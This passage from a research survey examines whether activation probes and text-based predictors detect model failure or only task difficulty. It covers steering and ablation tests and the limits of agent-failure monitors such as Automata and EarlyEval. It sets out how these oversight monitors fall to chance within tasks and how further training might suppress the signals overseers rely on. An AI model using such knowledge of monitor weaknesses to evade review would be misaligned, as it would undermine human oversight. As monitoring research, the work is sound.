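The argument explains the refusal result well, though the probe may mainly be predicting the next word. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens most strongly associated with the probe's direction are all forms of "as". The argument doesn't show that models never represent correctness, and Llama 3.2 3B appears to do so. On balanced samples from two sets of factual questions, its activations added 24.9 points for correctness on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. Most of Llama's advantage remained after Kazei removed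 the refusals. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

Kazei suggests that the cause is Llama's training, in which its developers taught it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. If so, the model has to represent how likely it is to be wrong once a decision depends on that likelihood. This is still a guess, because there is only one Llama model and the families differ in many other ways.

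### Stronger readers of the text

A fairer baseline for a probe is another language model trained to predict success from the same text. Kirin makes this comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A looped model puts each token through the same layers several times. Kirin asked Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, whether statements followed from a list of facts and rules. Kirin then trained a probe on the model's activations over the question and the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, and excluded from the test any attempts that had already stated an answer by then.

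| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the tokens written | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on the text | 0.552 |
| TF-IDF on the text | 0.641 |
| Probe on activations | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on the text | 0.770 |

DeBERTa, a language model designed for tasks such as classification, matched the probe using the text alone. If Qwen had been the only comparison, the probe would have seemed to use information that was missing from the text. Failing to find a signal in the text is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there. The tie between DeBERTa and the probe also depended on which answer was graded. Ouro often kept writing after it had answered, and when Kirin graded Ouro's first answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777.

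On 1,164 new questions, the probe did about as well as a baseline that combined token probabilities with simple facts about the question, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The probe scored 0.683 and the baseline 0.681. Together they scored 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so there may be no real improvement.

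Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it was detecting more than question difficulty. However, TF-IDF did so in 75% of the pairs and DeBERTa in 72%. On these questions, the probe and TF-IDF both seem mostly to have detected attempts that were about to rush to a wrong answer, and the signs were visible in the text.

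### Misleading wording

Another way to separate wording from meaning is to use requests in which the two conflict. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models to predict whether a request requires outside information, some processing of that information, or an action that changes something, such as a booking. These probes don't measure difficulty, but they too might rely on keywords. One misleading request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up live stock data, but the request already contains the answer.

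On ordinary requests, probes got all three requirements right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 83% to 86% for three text baselines, one of which used a sentence encoder. On 220 misleading requests, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the baselines 36% to 39%. The probes' lead more than doubled, which is good evidence that activations carry information about meaning as well as keywords. But the probes lost about a third of their accuracy, so they had relied partly on the same cues as the baselines.

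This evidence bears on only half of the dispute. A request's requirements don't depend on which model reads it, so any model that understands the request could supply the same signal. The four models' scores were very similar. A comparable test for difficulty would use problems that look easy but that people find hard, such as the 16-by-16 grid, and problems that look hard but have a short solution.

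### New benchmarks and programming languages

A probe that relies on the quirks of one set of questions should fail on another. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained probes to predict whether programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B would pass their tests. They then tested the probes after changing the programming language or switching between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks.

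| What the model has read | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | GPT-OSS, same language | GPT-OSS, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | 0.891 | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.669 |
| The problem and the program | 0.886 | 0.779 | 0.851 | 0.704 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem predicted success as well as one given the finished program, so the second probe must have mostly detected which problems the model tends to fail. For GPT-OSS, the program helped, but most of that benefit disappeared in a new language.

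All the probes lost accuracy when the language changed. When a model was asked whether its program was correct, the probability it gave to "Yes" predicted correctness almost as well as before, with the score falling from 0.759 to 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.696 to 0.691 for GPT-OSS. An overseer would therefore gain little from a trained probe in a new language, and perhaps nothing for GPT-OSS. Across benchmarks, a probe could do worse than asking. Qwen3-Coder's probe, trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, scored 0.697, while asking scored 0.815.

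Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on its program was right, which is closer to a test of self-knowledge. On LiveCodeBench, these probes scored 0.70 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.83 for GPT-OSS. Both fell to 0.48 when applied to BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing.

Successful transfer doesn't prove self-knowledge, because cues to a problem's difficulty can also carry over to a new benchmark. Notation and topic similarly survive when contest problems are translated into another human language. Campos and colleagues think probes for program correctness transfer largely because they detect difficult problems.

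### One model's activations against another's

The most direct test is to predict one model's failures from another model's activations. Both models receive the same question, so both sets of activations can reflect its topic, wording and apparent difficulty. Only the first model's activations can reflect whether that model has recalled a particular date, for example. Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test when they compared two models' self-predictions, and found only a small advantage for each model on its own answers.

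In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to test whether a model's own activations predict its success better than other models' activations do. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and later added one with 32 billion. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage. Gemma-2-9B's activations predicted its own success on factual questions slightly better than the other models' activations did, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success, which suggests that Gemma-2-9B represents the questions better in general.

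The two models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, which could hide any information in a model's activations that is specific to its own success. If Gemma's activations encoded only whether Gemma would succeed, they would still predict Llama's success most of the time. Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the probes they had trained on all questions but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

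On these questions, probes using a model's own activations outperformed probes using another model's in 11 of 12 factual comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers. The advantage was absent in early layers and grew from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the models, which would fit a model gradually retrieving a fact. On MATH, probes using a model's own activations did slightly worse, by 0.004 to 0.011.

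The factual advantage is probably real, since it appeared for every model and so can't be explained by one model understanding the questions better. Its size is harder to interpret because the test used only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, any information the other model's activations carry about its own success favors the wrong prediction. The advantage is also of little practical use, since the reported figures imply that a model's own activations reached an average AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.57 on these questions, close to guessing.

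The MATH result weakens the claim by Lugoloobi and colleagues that models encode their own notion of difficulty, because another model's activations might have predicted the same failures just as well. Lugoloobi and colleagues used different models and problems from Ashuach and colleagues, so the comparison still needs to be made on the AMC set.

Studies of what models write about themselves also have conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same information about how one of them behaves, and the other model predicted that behaviour just as well. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its answers were a better guide to its behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. This advantage may not require the model to have access to its own activations, since an explanation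 is also a sample of how the model tends to reason.

Two models, A and B, would show convincing evidence of self-knowledge if each one's activations predicted its own successes better than the other's activations did. For example, A's activations might predict A's successes with an AUROC of 0.70 and B's with 0.62, while B's activations score 0.63 for A and 0.69 for B. If A's activations scored higher for both models, A would just be better at reading the questions. Both probes should use the same training questions and a layer chosen on separate data, and a strong text-only model should be trained on the same labels for comparison. The test also needs enough questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

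An even stricter test would change the model and keep the questions the same. Researchers could teach a model some facts it lacks, then apply the old probe to the same questions without retraining the probe. If the predicted chance of success rose only for questions about the facts the model had learned, the wording couldn't explain the rise, because it hadn't changed.

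## Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Activations carry many details of a question from layer to layer, and some of those details have no effect on the answer. A probe that predicts difficulty therefore doesn't show that the model reasons for longer, or declines to answer, because a problem is hard.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's activations contained an estimate of how uncertain its next word would be. Researchers shifted the activations towards patterns typical of different levels of uncertainty, covering a range of 0.93 nats (a unit of entropy), but the output's uncertainty moved by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats. When they did the same with a signal for surprise, the output's uncertainty moved by about as much as the shift.

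### Steering and ablation

Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction d to the activations h:

h ← h + αd.

Researchers usually take the direction d from a probe's weights, or from the difference between the average activations on hard and easy problems. They often express the dose α in standard deviations of the activations along d. The model continues from the changed activations, and the researchers compare its output with that of ordinary runs.

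Ablation removes the signal:

h ← h − (h·d)d, where d has length 1.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and d = (0.6, 0.8). The reading along d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 1 changes h to (2.6, 1.8), which raises the reading to 3. Ablation changes h to (0.8, −0.6), which lowers the reading to 0. Steering tests whether the signal can change behaviour, while ablation tests whether behaviour depends on it. A model with a backup signal might respond to steering but not to ablation.

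A large push to a model's activations in almost any direction can disrupt the model, so the basic control is an equally large push in a random direction. Some researchers instead scale parts of the model up or down. Their controls should include randomly chosen parts, and parts whose outputs are about as large as those of the parts being tested. Testing several strengths also helps, because if the model uses the signal, the effect should change gradually with the strength of the push and reverse when the push is reversed.

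Checking the result with the same probe that supplied the steering direction is circular, because steering raises that probe's reading (from 2 to 3 in the example above) whatever the rest of the model does. A probe trained on other problems is a better check, and a change in the model's behaviour is better still.

The result of a steering experiment also depends on how researchers choose the direction. Suppose one activation equals difficulty plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But harder problems raise only the first activation, so the difference between the average activations on hard and easy problems points along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights would also lower the second activation, which difficulty doesn't affect, and the model might not respond even if it does use the difficulty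 signal.

### Steering a small mathematics model

Lugoloobi and Russell used the weights of a probe for human difficulty to steer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, at strengths from −3 ("easy") to +3 ("hard"). Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, with the largest gains at −3. It also made answers shorter and more likely to contain Python code. Steering towards "hard" made answers longer and mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems.

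They suggest that the model's representation of difficulty may be important for its reasoning. But the model's accuracy rose when it treated hard problems as easy. If it used this representation to decide how much work to do, its accuracy on those problems should have fallen.

Their own example, a contest problem, points to another explanation. The unsteered model only repeated a word fragment, and it did the same when pushed towards "hard". Pushing it towards "easy" led to the correct answer, but this didn't improve a line of reasoning, because the unsteered model hadn't produced one.

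A run that gets stuck repeating itself is always wrong and continues until it reaches the length limit. If the push mainly prevented such runs, it would raise accuracy and shorten answers without changing how the model judges difficulty. These failures may be common in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B because it is a base model.

The two pushes had roughly opposite effects, which is some evidence that the direction matters. However, Lugoloobi and Russell report no random-direction control, and they steered only one model. A useful check would be to compare accuracy only on problems where the unsteered model finishes its answer.

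### Scaling attention heads

Lee and colleagues changed attention heads, the components of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they left one head on at a time and measured how far its output pointed along their difficulty probe's direction. They then compared the results for the hardest and easiest problems, and picked four heads that responded more strongly to easy problems and four that responded more strongly to hard ones.

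To make a problem look harder, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the "easy" heads by 0.1 and those of the "hard" heads by 2.0. To make it look easier, they did the reverse. For problems with a difficulty label of 3, the probe's average prediction rose from 2.7 to 3.8 with the first change and fell to 1.6 with the second.

Lee and colleagues call this causal evidence that the heads specialise in perceiving difficulty. But the probe's prediction was almost certain to change, because they had chosen the heads for their effect on this probe, and heads in the last layer feed almost directly into the activations it reads.

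Making problems look harder also shortened Qwen's answers by 3% to 15%. The researchers think the model gives up early on problems that seem hard. If the answers had become longer, they could just as easily have attributed that to extra effort, so this result needs controls.

The revised version of the study adds controls. The researchers selected heads using one set of problems, then scaled them and measured the effect with a held-out probe trained on another set. For comparison, they also scaled random heads and heads with similarly large outputs. The table shows how much the held-out probe's predictions changed.

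| Intended effect | Heads scaled | Qwen | DeepSeek-trained Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Selected | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Easier | Matched for size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Easier | Random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Harder | Selected | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Harder | Matched for size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| Harder | Random | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

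The selected heads clearly beat both controls in only two of the six cases, the attempts to make problems look easier to the DeepSeek-trained model and to Llama. For Qwen, random heads lowered the prediction almost three times as much as the selected ones. When the aim was to make problems look harder to the DeepSeek-trained model, the size-matched heads had more than twice the effect of the selected ones. Lee and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their statement that the controls had much weaker or opposite effects.

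The effects on answer length are also inconsistent. Compared with scaling size-matched heads, making problems look harder lengthened answers by 36 tokens for Qwen and 289 for Llama, but shortened them by 101 for the DeepSeek-trained model. Making problems look easier also shortened that model's answers, by 49 tokens. These differences are statistically significant, so the heads affect the output. But Llama's answers grew by 267 tokens compared with no intervention, while the held-out probe's prediction rose by only 0.003, so something other than perceived difficulty probably lengthened them.

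### A pre-registered null result

Ishraq and colleagues ran a cleaner test, which they specified in advance. Their probe predicts the logarithm of the number of tokens Qwen3.5-4B will use on a problem. At layer 15, about halfway through the model, they shifted the activations of every prompt token by two standard deviations along the probe's direction. The model then reasoned without further intervention, twice per condition on each of 60 problems.

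The push moved the probe's readings in later layers by about 0.19 in the intended direction, compared with 0.01 for a random push. If reasoning length had followed those readings, pushing towards "long" would have produced 30% to 45% more tokens than pushing towards "short". The measured difference was 0.1%, with an interval from about 9% fewer tokens to 12% more. Accuracy stayed between 93% and 96%, so the push didn't damage the model.

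The change in later readings is weak evidence that the model processed the signal, because each layer adds its output to what it receives, so the push would partly persist anyway. The null result for length is more informative, but it covers only one model, layer, direction and strength of push. The probe's information was also spread across several components, so a push along one direction may leave most of the signal intact. Probes limited to the strongest component of each layer's activations reached a correlation of only 0.45 with reasoning length, compared with 0.75 for probes that used twenty.

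Ishraq and colleagues built this probe for a contest about robust answers. An answer counts as robust if the model still does well when someone rewords the problem or adds a contradictory premise that the model should notice. On 34 labelled cases from competition mathematics, answers were more robust when the predicted reasoning was shorter, with an AUROC of 0.88. The probe classified 28 cases correctly, compared with 24 for a predictor that used only the problem's length. On 137 cases from MATH, the relationship reversed and the AUROC fell to 0.35.

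The pattern probably reversed because the two sets test robustness differently. On MATH, one type of rewrite determined most of the labels, and 88% of the easiest problems had received it, against 45% of the hardest. The original pattern returned among 39 problems without that rewrite, but the researchers chose this subset after seeing the reversal. The probe may have measured the same property in both sets, but an overseer who relied on the pattern from competition problems would have sent the wrong MATH answers for review.

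### A direction that changes reasoning length

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found a direction that changes how long models reason. They took the activations at the start of reasoning and subtracted the average for the easiest MATH problems from the averages for harder ones. They then multiplied the mean of these differences by λ and added it at every layer and position. The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

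| Model | Tokens: λ = −0.2 | No steering | λ = +0.2 | Accuracy: λ = −0.2 | No steering | λ = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen, 7B | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 | 6% | 34% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen, 14B | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 | 15% | 51% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen, 32B | 266 | 5,881 | 7,274 | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 | 48% | 61% | 56% |

Length mostly rose and fell with the dose. General disruption would not easily explain this pattern, but the experiment had no random-direction control. The strongest negative dose probably did break the output of the three DeepSeek-trained models. They scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer.

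It is less clear whether the direction represents difficulty. These models reason for longer on harder problems, so the difference between hard and easy problems includes whatever controls length. Steering towards "hard" made the marker that ends the reasoning less likely, so the direction may encode little more than whether to continue. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) controlled length without starting from difficulty. It steered along directions associated with the end of reasoning, which changed the length smoothly until strong steering caused repetitive loops.

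Ishraq and colleagues may have found no effect because they steered at only one layer, only while the model read the problem, or along a probe's weights instead of a difference in averages. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, 2026) steered the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-trained Qwen at one layer on every token of its reasoning, by up to three standard deviations. Average length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens, as it did with random directions. Steering harder and throughout the reasoning was therefore not enough to produce an effect.

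However, Gjølbye and colleagues removed the effect of length from the activations and the difficulty labels before fitting their probe, which probably removed much of what could control length. The simplest explanation for the three studies' results is that Sheng and colleagues changed a length signal that accompanies difficulty. But Sheng and colleagues also steered at every layer, which alone could explain the contrast. Steering with their direction at a single layer, alongside a random control, would help separate these explanations.

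Gjølbye and colleagues also measured how straight a path the activations take as the model reasons. They divided the distance between the path's start and end by its total length, and adjusted for the number of tokens. On programming problems, reasoning models took straighter paths when the problem was harder. Erasing all linearly readable difficulty from the recorded activations left this relationship almost unchanged, at 0.483, so the pattern doesn't depend on the directions the probe reads. Finding out whether the model's behaviour depends on those directions would require ablating them while the model runs.

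Signals closer to the model's own chance of success have given mixed results. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that increasing a confidence direction after the model proposes an answer can shorten responses. Increasing it too early probably makes the model overconfident at steps where it should reconsider. In *ChainSearch* (2026), steering along directions associated with correct reasoning improved some answers on an artificial search task and made others worse, with no consistent gain.

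### Known and unknown names

There is stronger evidence that models use a related signal, whether they recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Across all four categories, some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the directions for unknown names was active for "Wilson Brown", an invented player, but not for LeBron James.

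Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Steering along the unknown-name direction made it decline nearly all of them, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Steering along the known-name direction made it slightly less likely to decline, and in one example it invented facts about Wilson Brown.

These pushes were about twice as large as the activations, so the ablation is more convincing. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, the model declined to answer far less often, so its ordinary behaviour depended on that direction. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

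*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how groups of internal features affect one another in a simplified copy of the model, then tested their explanations by changing those features in the original. A circuit for declining to answer is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. If a name is familiar but the model doesn't know the requested fact, the circuit may still be suppressed and the model may make up an answer. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

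Newer work suggests that the direction that best detects a signal may be a poor one for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a linear classifier separated real names from fake ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Steering along the classifier's direction hardly changed behaviour, and even made the models invent more, because it strengthened a mechanism that copies the name into the answer. Steering along a direction for declining to answer did change behaviour, although that direction was a weak detector of fake names.

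The two directions were 78 to 83 degrees apart in four models. On one test, turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the other made a model decline 60% of questions, up from 13%. The null results for difficulty probes may have a similar cause, and they don't rule out that models use difficulty in a form these probes miss.

### Why use matters to an overseer

An overseer can use a probe to flag likely errors even if the model doesn't use the signal that the probe reads. But whether the model uses the signal matters when developers train the model further.

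Suppose developers train a model to decline questions about names it doesn't know. Errors in the known-name signal then lead to wrong decisions, so training will tend to make the signal more accurate. Training doesn't correct a difficulty signal in this way if the model doesn't use it, and that signal may fade or move as the rest of the model changes. When Lee and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the four attention heads that responded more strongly to easy problems in the first model responded more strongly to hard ones in the second. A probe fitted before such a change could give misleading readings afterwards.

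Training that changes a model's behaviour may also suppress the signals that drive that behaviour. For example, if developers penalise a model for declining to answer, training may suppress the signal that makes it decline, and the overseer would lose a warning. Training is less likely to suppress a signal the model doesn't use, unless developers train against the probe's reading itself.

These are predictions, since none of these studies tracked both a signal the model uses and one it doesn't through the same training run. For now, an overseer should retest any probe on newly labelled problems after each round of training, even if steering suggests that the model uses the signal.

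## Telling a hard task from a failing attempt

Before a model starts work, an overseer can use a warning of failure to choose which tasks to review most closely. During an attempt, the overseer can use a warning to decide whether to stop or inspect it. A task's failure rate is enough for choosing what to review, but it can't guide a decision to stop an attempt, because it is the same for every attempt at the task, including those that will succeed.

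Studies of failure prediction usually report one AUROC calculated over attempts at many tasks. It reflects both how well a predictor tells hard tasks from easy ones and how well it tells failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. On large benchmarks, it depends almost entirely on the first ability.

### Two tasks and a hundred pairs

AUROC compares pairs of attempts, one failed and one successful. Some pairs come from the same task and the rest from different tasks. If w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

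pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × between-task AUROC.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. One agent tried each task ten times. It solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each attempt and scores it only by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs.

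| Failed attempt from | Successful attempt from | Pairs | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied |

A tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. The within-task AUROC is 0.5 because every same-task pair is tied. In the formula, w is 0.18 and the between-task AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99.

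The share of same-task pairs shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows, since each new task adds pairs with every other task. With 500 tasks, each solved in five of ten attempts, only 12,500 of 6.25 million pairs would come from the same task, or 0.2%. Real benchmarks have even fewer same-task pairs, because a task that the agent always or never solves contributes none. In one collection with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, the share was 0.07%. At that share, improving from random to perfect ranking within tasks would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.0003 if the ranking between tasks stayed the same.

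### Agents that try the same task repeatedly

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied this test to about 164,000 recorded attempts by agents, mostly at programming tasks. In every collection, more than 99.93% of the pairs consisted of attempts at different tasks or by different models. The largest collection has 80,036 attempts by three Llama 3 models. The researchers trained predictors on what the agent had written and done so far, and compared them with a "difficulty oracle" that uses only the model's failure rate on the task.

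| Turns read | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None (difficulty oracle) | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The oracle does as well as the best published failure predictors, whose reported pooled AUROCs range from 0.85 to 0.94, so a predictor can reach that range without any information about the attempt itself. The oracle isn't a practical tool, because it relies on results from other attempts at the same task. A predictor that used only the task's description and the name of the software project scored 0.60.

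In the second-largest collection, 67,074 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the predictors did no better than chance at telling successful attempts from failed ones on the same task. Their pooled AUROC was about 0.67, but within tasks it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to twenty.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested published predictors, since better ones might detect a signal that these missed. They rebuilt a monitor called Automata and matched its reported pooled score on complete attempts, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. Another, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, so there was no attempt to evaluate. After five steps, its variants had within-task AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.52.

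Some published scores also depend on information that an overseer wouldn't have. Testing a monitor a quarter of the way through an attempt requires knowing how long the attempt will last, and length is related to failure. Automata scored 0.63 at the quarter mark but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the work. The attempt's final length alone scored 0.61.

### Activations during an agent's work

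An agent's activations might show that an attempt is failing even when its actions don't. To test this, the researchers took attempts at the same 500 tasks by two models with public weights, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They ran the recorded text through each model again and trained linear probes on four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance.

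The probes did work, since they could identify the software project almost perfectly and recover the length of the text so far. But on Laguna's attempts, three simple measures of length beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09 on the usual metric, pooled AUROC. Within tasks, the length measures were no better than guessing.

With this much data, the Laguna test would probably have detected a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or higher. A strong early signal is therefore unlikely, at least in a form that a linear probe can read, but a weak one is possible. The test excluded Laguna's attempts longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory, and those may differ from the rest.

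### Later turns and weaker agents

Run-level failure becomes easier to predict as an attempt goes on. Some of the rise in the table could have occurred because short attempts dropped out of the sample, so the researchers followed the 63,657 attempts that lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

Failure is also easier to predict for weaker agents. In a third collection, with 17 models, the within-task AUROC for predicting failure was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These figures are rough because the collection has only about 59 same-task pairs per model. The Llama models, which have far more data, show a smaller difference in the same direction. After ten turns, the AUROC was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

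One possible reason is that weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while strong agents fail by writing a plausible but wrong fix. If so, such monitors will become less useful as agents improve.

### Hard issue, weak model or bad run

Differences between models can raise a predictor's score, just as differences between tasks can. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted the Rasch model to results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks, and its predictions of success had an AUROC of 0.937. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.715, because stronger agents succeed more often. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised it to 0.806, although these averages can't rank two tasks from the same benchmark.

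They therefore tested how well their own predictors ranked tasks within each benchmark. The best predictor using features available before any agent had tried the task reached a Spearman correlation of 0.40, or 0.23 on benchmarks it hadn't seen in training. AUROC alone would have made difficulty look much easier to predict than it is.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, separated the effects of task and model for seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had made one attempt at each of 500 software issues. The table covers attempts still running after 20 steps. Its last two columns group pairs of attempts at the same issue by which model failed.

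| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Same issue | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many other models fail the issue | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Which model is running | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Text of the last eight steps | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| All text so far | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The text predictors seem to have learned to identify which model wrote an attempt and how good that model usually is. They score about 0.60 on pairs from the same issue, but do worse than guessing when the stronger model failed. A predictor that could recognise a failing attempt would score above 0.5 whichever model had failed. After accounting for issue difficulty and the model's identity, Shi and Assunção could rule out the text changing the pooled AUROC by more than 0.02.

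The study examined only text, and it had just one attempt per model, so it couldn't compare attempts by the same model. For that comparison, it used an older set of repeated attempts by two Llama models at 522 issues. Differences between issues accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between attempts by the same model at the same issue accounted for 42%. Bad runs are therefore common, but current predictors can't identify them.

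The cause of a failure determines what an overseer should do. A retry can succeed after a bad run, but it will probably fail if the issue is beyond the model, and the overseer then needs a stronger model or a person. An alarm based on difficulty goes off mainly for the hard issues. Suppose half of all issues are easy and the model solves them 90% of the time, and half are hard and it solves them 10% of the time. Then nine in ten failures are on hard issues, where a retry succeeds only one time in ten.

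### Reasoning traces and token certainty

The same problem affects probes that read a model's activations while it reasons about a mathematics problem. An earlier study by Joey David reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that read only the first four tokens of the reasoning. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) trained a closely matched probe on public data. The data contained 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, all by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its within-task AUROC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527) on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare.

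The probe's score must have come from the problem rather than the attempt. Even its pooled score fell to 0.59 by the sixteenth token, probably because, as the model writes, the latest token's activations contain less about the question. Bulut also found that a high score doesn't require a probe. Among 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the results of other attempts at the same problem, usually just one, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873.

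A follow-up analysis found some signal specific to individual runs, mostly in three of the 22 problems. In two of these, failed solutions were only a sixth to a quarter as long as successful ones. The model had answered with little reasoning, and a probe trained on the same problem could often detect this within four tokens. But the three problems accounted for only 84 of 2,178 failures. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems averaged 0.556 after 32 tokens and did slightly worse later.

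An overseer without access to activations might use the model's certainty about each token instead. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures of this on five reasoning models and three sets of mathematics and science questions. One measure takes the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the most likely and twentieth most likely next tokens, and averages it over the response. It scored a correct response higher than an incorrect one in 80% of pairs from different questions, but only 58% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the figure for different questions, because 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

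Certainty also indicates a question's difficulty earlier in a response than it indicates whether the response is correct. Certainty over the first thousand tokens ranks questions by difficulty about as well as certainty over the whole response. But certainty over the opening tokens is almost no help in telling which responses to a question are correct. Certainty near the end is more useful for this, with an AUROC of 0.633 when the researchers used only the tokens of the final answer.

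Zhou and colleagues used the early signal to decide how many responses to sample. They sampled responses to a question until 32 had begun with high certainty, up to a limit of 256 responses, so harder questions got more attempts. They used the late signal to weight a vote on the answer, giving more weight to responses with high certainty in their last 500 tokens. This achieved 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a simple majority vote over 256 responses, and used 18% as many tokens. The early signal reduced token use, and the late signal added about one percentage point of accuracy.

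### Probes that read intermediate answers

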